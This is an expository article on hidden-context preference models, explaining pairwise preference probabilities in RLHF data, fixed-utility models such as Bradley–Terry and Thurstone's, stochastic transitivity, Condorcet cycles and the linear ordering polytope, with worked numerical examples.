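# Hidden-context preference models: preference as the probability that one option beats another in a randomly drawn context

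## What is a hidden-context preference model?

A hidden-context preference model is a mathematical description of preference for cases where the better of two options depends on something the observer does not see. The data are comparisons in which someone picks the better of two essays, wines or chatbot answers. Someone else, or the same person a week later, may pick the other. The model attributes this disagreement to a context (who is judging, by what standard, in what circumstances) that can change between comparisons and is not recorded in the data. The preference for a over b is then the probability that a is better in a randomly drawn context.

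Much of the current interest comes from the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to compare pairs of responses and use the answers to train the model. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), an analyst of such data typically has the prompt, the two responses, and a label for the response that the rater preferred. The analyst therefore doesn't know who the rater was, what mood they were in, or what they took "better" to mean.

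### The definition

Take a finite set of options a, b, c and so on. A utility is a number that measures how good an option is, with higher numbers for better options. In a hidden-context model the utility depends on two things, the option and the context, so that u(a,z) is the utility of option a in context z. Within any one context the utilities put the options in an order from best to worst, which is a ranking. The context distribution gives the probability of each context. The pairwise probability of a over b is

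p(a,b) = Pr[u(a,z) > u(b,z)] + ½ · Pr[u(a,z) = u(b,z)]

where the probabilities run over the random draw of z. This is the definition that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, put at the base of their analysis of RLHF. Once z is known, no chance remains: a wins, b wins, or the two tie. All the randomness sits in the context.

Ties count as one half so that p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1 for every pair. Suppose a beats b in 60% of contexts and ties with it in the other 40%. Counting only wins would give a 0.6 and b 0, which sum to 0.6. Counting each tie as half a win for both gives 0.8 and 0.2. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the same convention. There, the context is a person, and the pairwise probability is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to another.

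The majority relation places a above b whenever p(a,b) exceeds one half. An option's expected utility is its utility averaged over the context distribution.

### A worked example

Siththaranjan and colleagues supply a small case with three options and three kinds of context.

| Share of contexts | u(a) | u(b) | u(c) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 | a, b, c |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 | b, c, a |
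| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 | c, b, a |
| Expected utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 | |

The probability p(a,b) is the sum of the shares of the rows in which a has a higher number than b. This happens only in the first row (10 against 3), so p(a,b) = 0.6. Option a also beats c only in the first row, so p(a,c) = 0.6. Option b beats c in the first two rows, so p(b,c) = 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Each entry below is the probability that the row's option beats the column's.

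| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The majority relation ranks a above b above c. Expected utility gives the same order here, though the definitions don't guarantee this.

### One context for both options

Each comparison draws one context, and both options are judged in it. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that a person who looks at two handwriting specimens in a generous mood will probably see more merit than usual in both. For example, specimens a and b might seem worth 5 and 6 in a generous mood and 1 and 2 in a stern one, with the two moods equally likely. Specimen b wins in either mood, so p(b,a) = 1. If the mood were drawn separately for each specimen, a would win by 5 to 2 in the quarter of cases where it got the generous mood and b the stern one, so p(b,a) would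 fall to 0.75. Thurstone also noted an opposite effect, in which one unusually fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. A context can represent this effect too, because it determines both utilities.

Rubinstein and Segal (2012) compare two procedures in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*. In "random ordering", which they take from Block and Marschak's *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959), a person draws one ordering of the options and uses it to rank both options in the pair. In "random sampling", the person draws a separate value for each option. Hidden-context models use random ordering. The two procedures generally give different results, but they give the same table in the 60–30–10 example because a's utility is always either the highest or the lowest, and c's utility never changes.

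Each comparison uses a newly drawn context, so people may compare a with b in one context and b with c in another.

### Four readings of a context

Nothing so far settles what z is, and Siththaranjan and colleagues put four quite different things under the one letter.

The hidden context may be the person stating the preference. In one example, a chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users are high-income and each group prefers the answer that suits it, the probability that a randomly drawn user prefers an answer without the grant to one that mentions it is 0.8.

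The hidden context may be the criterion used to compare the responses. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, half the comparisons concern which response is more helpful and the other half which is less harmful. A list of tools for cutting down a stop sign is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, so the winner depends on which half of the dataset the comparison belongs to. This context was not fully hidden in the original data. The harmlessness half mostly contained prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour, so a model trained on both halves could infer the criterion from the prompt. To hide the criterion, the researchers had to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one.

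A context may also be an unrecorded circumstance. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention the day of the week and the month of the year. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds the timing and framing of the question, the order of the two responses on the screen, and the wording of the instructions.

Lastly, the hidden context may be a momentary error of judgement. In this case, a person has a settled utility for each option, but each judgement adds an independent random error, drawn from a bell curve, to each utility. The context z is the list of these errors, one for each option. Older models of noisy judgement fit inside the framework in this way.

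The formula for p(a,b) and everything derived from it are the same in all four cases, but the meaning of a value of 0.6 depends on what the contexts are. If contexts are persons, four people in ten would rather have b, and choosing a overrules them. If contexts are criteria, the 0.6 depends on how the criteria were mixed in the data, and a different mix would have produced a different number without any judge changing their mind. If contexts are circumstances, the same person may want a on most days and b on the others, which leaves open which days ought to count. If contexts are errors, the four votes in ten for b are mistakes, which the judges would presumably take back if they noticed them. This last reading is the only one on which it is natural to treat a large majority as evidence about which option is really better.

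Halpern and colleagues criticize the common RLHF practice of treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth, even where the annotators hold different values. Economists draw a similar distinction. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) observes that in a model of a population, the only randomness is in which individual is chosen, and each individual can be perfectly consistent. The same mathematics can also describe one person whose choices vary, but then it is not obvious that the person is rational. Thurstone had already applied one equation both to a single observer who judges many times (his Case I) and to a group whose members judge once each (Case II). He thought extending the equation to groups was safe for judgments of lifted weights but less certain for handwriting, where a group might be "split in some curious way with prejudices" for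 or against features of a specimen.

Some answers have no preference behind them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* uses a separate symbol for this absence of an attitude. If judges with no view always pick whichever response appears first, and the display order is random, p(a,b) is exactly one half. It is also one half when the population is evenly split or when everyone is indifferent. The paper proposes asking the same person again under varied conditions and checking whether the answer holds. That is sensible, but it requires repeated answers from the same person, which a single label per pair does not provide.

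### What the averaging discards

Comparisons lose two things on the way from u(a,z) to p(a,b).

The first is how much better an option is. In the 60–30–10 example, if the 10 in a's column becomes 3.1, a still beats b and c in exactly the same contexts, so the pairwise table doesn't change. But a's expected utility drops from 6 to 1.86, which takes it from the best option on that measure to the worst. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with two options and two equally likely contexts. Option a always has utility 0. In one version b has utility 3 or −1, for an average of 1; in the other it has 1 or −3, for an average of −1. Both versions give p(a,b) = 0.5, so no number of comparisons could reveal which option has the higher average utility. Similarly, in the Pell Grant case, a slight annoyance to each of many students outvotes a large benefit to each of a few.

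Second, the pairwise probabilities don't show which contexts an option's wins come from. Suppose one judge ranks three options b, a, c and another ranks them c, a, b. Every pairwise probability is one half. If the judges instead rank them a, b, c and c, b, a, every pairwise probability is still one half, but a has gone from both judges' second choice to one judge's favourite and the other's last choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this pair of cases in a proof about voting rules.

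The 60–30–10 table has the same kind of ambiguity. It comes from the rankings a, b, c in 60% of contexts, b, c, a in 30% and c, b, a in 10%. A different set of rankings gives identical entries: a, b, c in 50%, b, c, a in 30%, b, a, c in 10% and c, a, b in 10%. In the first set, a always either beats both b and c or loses to both, whereas in the second it beats only one of them in 20% of contexts.

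This second loss can cause problems when contexts are people. A person who likes a today will probably like similar things tomorrow, and averaging over all annotators drops the link between the two judgements. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) criticizes even methods that keep a distribution of utilities for each option, because they average over z separately at each option and lose what the paper calls "persistent annotator identity".

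### Randomness that more data does not remove

An observer who has collected few comparisons is uncertain about p(a,b) because of sampling error. If the true value is 0.6, the observed share in a sample of 100 comparisons has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a share of 53% or 67% would not be surprising. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to about half a point. Collecting more comparisons does not reduce the randomness of the context, so the next comparison is as unpredictable as the first even after the observed share has settled at 0.6.

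A record of z would remove this uncertainty. An observer who knew which row of the example applied could predict every comparison with certainty, because the winner never varies within a row. Without that record, an observer could know the distribution of z exactly and still give one option only a 0.6 probability of beating another. Siththaranjan and colleagues emphasize this point when they introduce their method, distributional preference learning, which gives each option a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. The range represents the effect of hidden context, and it may not narrow to a point even with unlimited data.

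### Where the term comes from

Siththaranjan and colleagues gave "hidden context" its present meaning in preference learning, and *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* took the phrase from them. Widmer and Kubat had already used the term in another sense in their 1994 report, *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*. They studied programs that learn a category from a stream of examples while unseen changes alter the category itself. For example, they note that "mild weather" means different things in Siberia and Central Africa. Each of their contexts lasts for a while before another replaces it, so it helps a program to detect the change and discard its old examples. In a preference model, contexts occur at random, so there is no change to detect, and the observer pools all the examples.

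The idea is decades older than either use. Thurstone introduced most of it by describing an observer who gives different verdicts on the same pair on different occasions. Block and Marschak added the rest with random orderings, an early form of what psychologists and economists call random utility models. When there are no ties, their version is as general as any other for pairwise probabilities, since p(a,b) depends only on which option is ahead in each context. Each annotator, criterion or mood can therefore be replaced by the ranking it produces. With three options, even thousands of contexts reduce to at most six rankings.

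## How does it differ from a model with one fixed utility and random error?

The more familiar way to describe judgements that vary is to give each option a single utility and let chance enter when someone compares two of them. In a fixed-utility model,

p(a,b) = F(u(a) − u(b))

where F is an increasing curve that turns a difference in utility into a probability. F(0) is one half, so two equally good options split the votes, and F(x) + F(−x) = 1, so the probabilities of a over b and of b over a sum to one. Adding the same number to every utility changes nothing.

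In a model with one fixed utility and random error, the probability p(a,b) of choosing a over b measures how far apart the two options are in utility. Psychologists had built scales of sensation on this idea since Gustav Fechner's work in the nineteenth century. Davidson and Marschak (1958) applied it to utility in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*. They define u as a utility function if p(a,b) is at least p(c,d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) is at least u(c) − u(d). A probability of 0.6 therefore means that a is slightly better than b, while 0.9 means that the difference is much larger.

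Hidden-context models have no such link between probability and distance. In the 60–30–10 example, b beats c with probability 0.9, although their utilities never differ by more than 1. Option a beats b with probability only 0.6, although it is 7 units better in most contexts.

### Choosing the curve

Thurstone took F from the normal distribution. His Case V is the model of momentary bell-curve errors described earlier, with the same spread for every option. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, two statisticians, used the logistic curve in 1952, which gives

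p(a,b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) from his Choice Axiom. Suppose a large menu contains a smaller one that includes a. The axiom says that the probability of picking a from the large menu equals the probability of picking any of the smaller menu's options from the large menu, times the probability of picking a when only the smaller menu is offered. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) explains that this is equivalent to requiring that the odds of a against b don't depend on what else is available. If every option has some chance of being picked, the axiom holds exactly when each option can be given a positive number v so that its probability of being picked is its v divided by the sum of v over the menu. For a menu of two, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with v(a) = e^u(a).

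A third curve, the Laplace distribution, fits a model that Dawkins proposed in 1969. In that model, each option has a threshold, which is lower for better options, and a person's level of excitation varies randomly. The person picks the option whose threshold the excitation has passed, or picks at random if it has passed both.

The choice among these curves matters less than one might expect. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives a formula for each model for calculating the third probability in a triple from the other two. The table applies these formulas to two of the probabilities in the 60–30–10 example.

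| Curve F | Model | p(a,c) when p(a,b) = 0.6 and p(b,c) = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Thurstone's Case V | 0.938 |
| Logistic | Bradley–Terry, Luce | 0.931 |
| Laplace | Dawkins | 0.920 |

The three predictions are so close that, according to Yellott, all three models fitted Dawkins's own data very well. The actual value of p(a,c) in the example is 0.6, far from all three predictions. The three models must therefore share an assumption that is wrong for this example.

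### Constant utility and random utility

In a 1965 handbook chapter, Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes sorted models of variable choice into two classes. In a constant utility model, the utilities stay fixed and the choice is random, with probabilities that depend on those utilities. In a random utility model, the utilities themselves vary from one occasion to the next, and the person always chooses the option with the highest utility at that moment. A hidden-context model is a random utility model, because its utilities vary with the randomly drawn context.

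Economists came to use choice probabilities separately. *Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant, 2018) traces this use to a 1936 article in which Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen represented a consumer's hesitation between x and y by the probability that the consumer judges x greater than y. Other economists mostly ignored the idea until the 1950s, when Jacob Marschak and others took it up. It became standard practice only from the 1980s, largely through Daniel McFadden's 1974 logit model.

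The general form comes from Block and Marschak's random orderings. Doignon and Saito (2022), in *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes*, credit them with showing that random utility models are in many cases equivalent to random orderings.

A hidden-context model is much less constrained than a fixed-utility model, as a count of free parameters suggests. Five options form ten pairs. Once F is chosen, a fixed-utility model must produce all ten preference probabilities from four parameters (five utilities, less one because only differences matter). A hidden-context model can assign a probability to each of the 120 possible rankings of the five options, so it has 119 free parameters (120, less one because the probabilities sum to 1) to produce the same ten probabilities.

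The term "random utility" can mislead because its meaning varies. Doignon and Saito note that economists use "random utility model" for probability distributions over strict rankings, while psychologists often replace the rankings with other relations. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) uses "random utility" for a fixed utility plus a random error, and reserves "random expected utility" for models in which the utility function itself is random.

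### Bradley–Terry as a hidden-context model

Bradley–Terry belongs to both of Luce and Suppes's classes. Adding an independent error to each option's fixed utility produces the model if the errors come from the Gumbel distribution (Yellott's "double exponential"), a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. As in Thurstone's model, the list of errors is the hidden context.

One way to produce a Gumbel error is to take a random waiting time Y, of the kind that describes radioactive decay, and use −log Y. Option a then wins when

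u(a) − log Y(a) > u(b) − log Y(b)

which rearranges to

Y(a) / e^u(a) < Y(b) / e^u(b)

Each side of the last line is again a random waiting time, like the wait for an alarm that goes off at an average rate of e^u. Option a wins if its alarm goes off first. The probability of this is its alarm's share of the combined rate, e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Yellott attributes this result to Holman and Marley, and the argument also works for menus of any size.

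Yellott asked whether independent errors with any distribution other than the Gumbel also satisfy Luce's axiom. For choices between two options, some do, though they are very unnatural. When people also choose among three options at a time, only the Gumbel distribution does. McFadden had proved a similar result in 1974 under an extra assumption.

Another argument for the Gumbel distribution doesn't start from Luce's axiom. Suppose someone chooses one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If we instead offer the same number of identical copies of each drink, the probability of choosing coffee should presumably stay the same. Yellott proves that among models with independent, identically distributed errors, only the Gumbel version guarantees this for every set of utilities.

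So a model with one fixed utility and random error is a special case of a hidden-context model, with a strong restriction on how context can affect preferences.

### Separate draws and shared draws

The restriction concerns how contexts move the options relative to each other. For example, two options might have utilities u(a,z) = z + 0.01 and u(b,z) = z, where z is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Option a is better in every context, so p(a,b) = 1, even though the two utilities have almost the same distribution. If z were drawn independently for each option, a would win with probability 0.503.

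Other cases fall between these two extremes. For normally distributed utilities with the same spread, Yellott's formula divides the difference in average utility by the standard deviation times √(2 − 2r), where r is the correlation between the two utilities. With an average difference of 0.01, p(a,b) is 0.503 when r is 0, 0.528 when r is 0.99, and 0.760 when r is 0.9999. It reaches 1 when the correlation is perfect. The averages and spreads are the same throughout, so the two separate distributions are not enough to determine p(a,b).

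A model can have correlated errors and still belong to the fixed-utility family. A shift common to all options cancels in every comparison, as Yellott points out, so a judge's mood does not affect the result if it raises or lowers every option by the same amount. If the errors that remain after removing the common shift are independent and have the same distribution for every option, the model is still a fixed-utility model. Contexts can violate these conditions in two ways.

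Hidden contexts can move the utilities of some options together and others separately. Add a third option c to the example, with an independent utility drawn from the same bell curve as z. Then p(a,b) = 1, while p(b,c) = 0.5 and p(a,c) = 0.503. So a and b are as far apart as two options can be when compared directly, but they are almost equally likely to beat c.

Contexts can also change some options' utilities more than others', as in the 60–30–10 example. Option a's utility jumps between 0 and 10, b's varies between 1 and 3, and c's is always 2. Drawing a separate context for each option would give the same table here, so the difference from the fixed-utility model comes entirely from the unequal spreads.

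Davidson and Marschak gave a real example of the z + 0.01 case. A person will always choose 6 cents over 5 cents, and will always choose a large sum over nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so by Davidson and Marschak's definition the two differences in utility would have to be equal, which they called "intuitively absurd". They therefore assumed that no probability is ever exactly 0 or 1. They admitted that this meant the theory could not apply to any set of options containing such a pair, even if an experiment left the pair out. A hidden-context model needs no such exclusion, because more money is better in every context, however small the difference.

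Some models allow the errors to have unequal spreads and any pattern of correlation, usually through a multivariate normal distribution. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes these models as very flexible but not straightforward to estimate.

### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

The difference between the two kinds of model shows up in how pairwise probabilities combine. If a usually beats b and b usually beats c, how often should a beat c? Suppose that p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both at least one half. There are three standard conditions:

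- Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(a,c) to be at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires p(a,c) to be at least as large as the smaller of p(a,b) and p(b,c).
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(a,c) to be at least as large as the larger of the two.

Every fixed-utility model obeys the strong form, whichever increasing curve F it uses. The difference u(a) − u(c) is the sum of u(a) − u(b) and u(b) − u(c). Both terms are nonnegative, so the sum is at least as large as either one. Because F is increasing, the corresponding probabilities follow the same order.

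Davidson and Marschak give an equivalent form of the strong condition. If a beats b at least half the time, then a must do at least as well as b against any third option. For example, in a chess league with a single scale of skill, the better of two players has the better chance against any third player.

The 60–30–10 example breaks this rule. Option a beats b with probability 0.6, and b beats c with probability 0.9, so strong transitivity would require a to beat c with probability at least 0.9. In the example, p(a,c) is only 0.6. This is why none of the three curves came close, and no other curve would do better. The example does meet the moderate form, because p(a,c) exactly equals the minimum required, which is the smaller of 0.6 and 0.9.

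For three options, Davidson and Marschak show that the strong form is also enough for a fixed utility to exist, leaving aside borderline cases with ties. With more options it isn't enough, because a fixed utility also constrains comparisons between pairs that have no option in common. If p(a,b) is at least p(c,d), then p(a,c) must be at least p(b,d). This "quadruple condition" follows from rearranging the inequality u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). Davidson and Marschak prove that it guarantees a utility function when the set of options has no gaps.

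The moderate form has a family of models of its own. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a formula that Halff proposed in 1976:

p(a,b) = F((u(a) − u(b)) / d(a,b))

The new term d(a,b) is a distance between the options that reflects how similar they are and how easy they are to compare. When this distance is small, even a small difference in utility can make one option almost certain to win. This includes the case of two nearly identical options whose utilities rise and fall together across contexts. According to He and Natenzon, many common models of random choice, including logit and probit, are special cases.

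The formula implies moderate transitivity because distances obey the triangle inequality: going from a to c directly is never longer than going by way of b. The ratio for a and c is therefore at least

[(u(a) − u(b)) + (u(b) − u(c))] / [d(a,b) + d(b,c)]

A fraction made by adding two numerators and two denominators lies between the two original fractions, and strictly between them if they differ. The ratio for a and c therefore can't fall below the smaller of the other two ratios, and must exceed it if those two differ. The 60–30–10 table falls just outside this family because its p(a,c) equals the smaller of the other two probabilities. Had p(a,c) been 0.61, the logistic version of the formula could have reproduced the table by making b about fifty times closer to c than to a.

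Hidden-context models as a whole need not satisfy even the weak form, since their majority relation can run in a circle.

### An exact test for Bradley–Terry

Strong transitivity is a test for the whole fixed-utility family. Bradley–Terry makes a sharper prediction. Its odds of a over b, p(a,b)/p(b,a), are equal to v(a)/v(b). Multiply the odds of a over b, of b over c and of c over a, and every v cancels, leaving 1. In terms of probabilities,

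p(a,b) · p(b,c) · p(c,a) = p(b,a) · p(c,b) · p(a,c)

For the 60–30–10 example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.216 and the right side is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.024. The two sides would have to be equal, but they differ by a factor of nine.

Conversely, if the equation holds for every three options and no probability is 0 or 1, one set of fixed utilities reproduces all the probabilities. Any option can serve as the reference, with utility 0, and every other option's utility is the logarithm of its odds against the reference. The equation then guarantees that these utilities also give the right probabilities for pairs that don't include the reference. With ten options, nine utilities have to account for 45 probabilities, so an exact fit places 36 separate restrictions on the probabilities.

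A mixed population can fail the test even if every judge in it passes. Suppose half the judges assign v-values of 9, 9 and 1 to options a, b and c, and the other half assign 1, 9 and 1. Each half follows Bradley–Terry exactly. Averaging the two halves gives p(a,b) = 0.3, p(b,c) = 0.9 and p(a,c) = 0.7. The left side of the equation is then 0.081 and the right side is 0.049. Economists call this kind of average a mixed logit model.

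The averaged table still satisfies strong transitivity, since b beats a with probability 0.7, a beats c with 0.7, and b beats c with 0.9. Some fixed-utility model therefore fits it perfectly, with option a halfway between b and c. But nobody in the population has those utilities, because one group thinks a is as good as b and the other thinks a is no better than c.

### When winners and losers are independent

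In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) give a different condition, based on how the data arise. Each record in their dataset has a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. (They call the prompt the "context", but it is visible, unlike z.) They prove that Bradley–Terry holds if, for a given prompt, the winner and the loser are drawn independently from a distribution of winners and a distribution of losers.

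Let w(a) be the probability of drawing a as the winner and l(a) the probability of drawing it as the loser. A record in which a beats b has probability w(a)l(b), and one in which b beats a has probability w(b)l(a). The odds of a over b are the ratio of these probabilities, which equals v(a)/v(b), where v(a) = w(a)/l(a). Each option therefore has its own number v, and its Bradley–Terry utility is log v.

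For example, suppose a strong language model writes the winners and produces responses a, b and c with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A weak one writes the losers, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The v-values are 3, 1 and 0.2, so p(a,b) = 0.75, p(b,c) = 0.83 and p(a,c) = 0.94. Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can ensure independence by using separate "good" and "bad" generators, which guarantees an exact fit. But the scores describe the two generators, and they match human preferences only to the extent that the choice of generators does.

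When people judge the pairs, hidden context tends to break the independence, because the loser is a clue to the context and the context affects which response wins. Suppose a dataset mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. If a refusal loses, that suggests the judge was looking for helpfulness, so the winner is more likely to be a detailed answer, even a dangerous one.

Dependence of this kind does not prove that Bradley–Terry fails, however. By the second half of the theorem, every Bradley–Terry table could come from some pair of independent distributions, but the real data may have come about differently, for instance because the developers compared certain pairs more often than others. The product test avoids this complication because it uses only the probability of each result given that the pair was compared.

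## Which preferences can hidden contexts produce, and when do they run in circles?

Option a can beat b in most contexts, b can beat c in most, and c can beat a in most, even though no single context can contain all three preferences. The standard example, from the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, needs only three equally likely contexts.

| Ranking in the context | a above b? | b above c? | c above a? |
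|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | yes | yes | no |
| b, c, a | no | yes | yes |
| c, a, b | yes | no | yes |

Each column contains two yeses, so p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,a) are all 2/3, and the majority relation is a cycle. The contexts might be three people, or three criteria, such as accuracy, brevity and tone, that one judge applies on different occasions.

No fixed utility can reproduce this table, since it would need u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a). The table also fails the product test for Bradley–Terry, which requires the odds around the circle to multiply to 1, because here they multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use the same three probabilities in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show that a scoring model can fail no matter how well it represents the responses.

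### How many contexts a cycle needs

Two contexts cannot produce a cycle. If one has more weight, the majority relation follows it and uses the other only to break ties, which gives an ordinary ranking, possibly with some ties left. If the weights are equal, a ranks above b only when a is at least as good in both contexts and strictly better in one. Each step around a cycle would then lower the utility in at least one context and raise it in neither, so the cycle could not return to its starting point.

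If one context has weight above one half and ranks the options without ties, the majority relation copies its ranking, so there is no cycle however many other contexts there are. If that context has ties, a cycle is possible. Suppose a context with weight 0.52 makes all three options equally good, and Condorcet's three rankings have weight 0.16 each. Then p(a,b) = 0.26 + 0.32 = 0.58, where 0.26 comes from the ties and 0.32 from the two rankings that place a above b. The other two probabilities around the cycle are also 0.58, so the cycle remains.

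### Every possible table is an average of rankings

A single ranking has a pairwise table, with a 1 where the row's option ranks above the column's and a 0 where it ranks below. The table of a hidden-context model is the average of these tables, weighted by the probabilities of the rankings. Conversely, any weighted average of single-ranking tables is the table of a hidden-context model whose contexts are those rankings. Allowing ties adds no new tables, because a context with ties has the same table as two equally likely rankings that break the ties in opposite ways.

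Mathematicians call the set of all these averages the linear ordering polytope. A polytope is a flat-sided solid in any number of dimensions, and the corners of this one are the single rankings. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017) state in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* that some distribution over rankings produces a given table exactly when the table is a point in this polytope.

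With three options, the numbers p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,a) determine the whole table, so each table is a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Six of the cube's eight corners are rankings. At the other two, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), the preference runs in a circle with certainty, in opposite directions. The tables that hidden contexts can produce fill the cube except for a slice around each of these two corners.

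### The triangle condition

To find where the slices begin, consider the three statements "a above b", "b above c" and "c above a". No ranking can satisfy all of them, because they form a circle. No ranking can violate all of them either, because the reversed statements also form a circle. So every ranking satisfies one or two. The average number satisfied must therefore lie between 1 and 2, and this average is the sum of the three probabilities:

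1 ≤ p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) ≤ 2

This is the triangle condition. It rules out three probabilities of 0.9 around a cycle, since they sum to 2.7, which is above the limit of 2. The probabilities in Condorcet's example sum to exactly 2, the most the condition allows. The 60–30–10 table also satisfies the condition, since its probabilities sum to 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.9.

The upper limit is easier to interpret in the form

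p(a,c) ≥ p(a,b) + p(b,c) − 1

If a beats b in 90% of contexts and b beats c in 90%, each comparison fails in 10%. Even if these exceptions never coincide, they cover only 20% of contexts, so a beats c in at least 80%. Equivalently, c beats a in at most 10% + 10% = 20%. In general, p(a,c) is at most p(a,b) + p(b,c). This is called the triangle inequality because, similarly, the distance from a to c is at most the distance by way of b.

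Moderate stochastic transitivity implies the triangle condition. A table that satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity has no cycle, so we can label any three options a, b and c such that x = p(a,b), y = p(b,c) and w = p(a,c) are all at least one half. The sum p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) is then x + y + 1 − w. Moderate stochastic transitivity makes w at least the smaller of x and y, so x + y − w is at most the larger of them, which is at most 1, and the sum cannot exceed 2. Since x + y is at least 1 and w is at most 1, the sum cannot fall below 1.

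Weak stochastic transitivity doesn't imply the triangle condition. Suppose p(a,b) = 1, p(b,c) = 1 and p(a,c) = ½. This satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, because p(a,c) is not below ½, but the sum round the circle is 2.5, which violates the triangle condition. No contexts could produce these probabilities, because a would have to beat b and b would have to beat c in every context, yet a would have to lose to c in half of them (or tie with it in all of them). The triangle condition doesn't imply weak stochastic transitivity either, as Condorcet's example shows.

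An experimenter testing whether choices fit a hidden-context model should therefore use the triangle condition, not the weak form of transitivity. Judgements that are consistent in every context can still produce a majority cycle, and some tables without a cycle cannot come from such judgements.

### Six or more options

Checking the triangle condition for every three options is still enough with four or five options, but not with six or more. Doignon and Rexhep (2015), in *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes*, credit this result to Dridi, who proved it in 1980.

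A small example shows the failure at six options. Its options form three pairs, a with x, b with y and c with z. Each of a, b and c beats its own partner in 60% of contexts and the other two of x, y and z in every context. Any other two options are even. The majority relation has no cycle, and the probabilities satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity, so every three options pass the triangle condition.

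But no contexts can produce it. An upset here means that x beats a, y beats b or z beats c. Two upsets can't happen in the same context. Since a always beats y and b always beats x, a context where x beats a and y beats b would have to rank x above a, a above y, y above b, and b above x, which is impossible. The probabilities of the three upsets can therefore sum to at most 1, but in the table they sum to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2.

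Doignon and Rexhep call the inequality behind this argument a fence inequality and credit it to two groups who found it independently. One group was Cohen and Falmagne, who described their result in an unpublished 1978 manuscript as a counterexample to a conjecture of Marschak.

Beyond six options, the number of separate inequalities explodes. The counts in the last column come from Doignon and Rexhep.

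| Options | Rankings | Inequalities needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 20 |
| 5 | 120 | 40 |
| 6 | 720 | 910 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 87,472 |
| 8 | 40,320 | at least 488,602,996 |

For five options, 20 of the 40 inequalities require only that no probability be negative, and the other 20 are triangle conditions (two for each of the ten triples). For six options, these two kinds account for only 70 of the 910 inequalities. According to Davis-Stober and colleagues, nobody had a complete list for eight or more options as of 2017.

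A result from computer science gives reason to doubt that anyone will find a short general list. Finding the ranking that disagrees least, in total, with a given collection of rankings is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The total disagreement is a weighted sum of the entries in a ranking's table. A weighted sum over a flat-sided solid always reaches its minimum at a corner, and the corners here are the rankings. So if a list of inequalities described the solid and grew only moderately with the number of options, linear programming would find the best ranking quickly. Doignon and Rexhep conclude that no such list exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. Doignon and Saito report a related 1989 result by Fishburn and Falmagne, that no finite set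 of simple conditions is enough for every number of options.

A particular table can still be tested. With eight options, a computer can search directly for 40,320 nonnegative weights, one for each ranking, that make the weighted average of the rankings equal the table. Davis-Stober and colleagues describe a more efficient method. One can build a ranking by adding the options to an empty set one at a time, from worst to best. Each ranking is then a path through a network whose nodes are the sets of options, and a distribution over rankings is a flow along these paths. For eight options, the network has 1,024 links, and the only inequalities require the flow along each link to be nonnegative. The network still roughly doubles in size with every added option, so the method can handle somewhat larger tables, but the problem remains hard.

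### How strong a cycle can be

In Condorcet's example, each of the three probabilities around the cycle is 2/3. The probabilities in a cycle of three options can't all exceed 2/3, because their sum would then exceed 2, which the triangle condition rules out.

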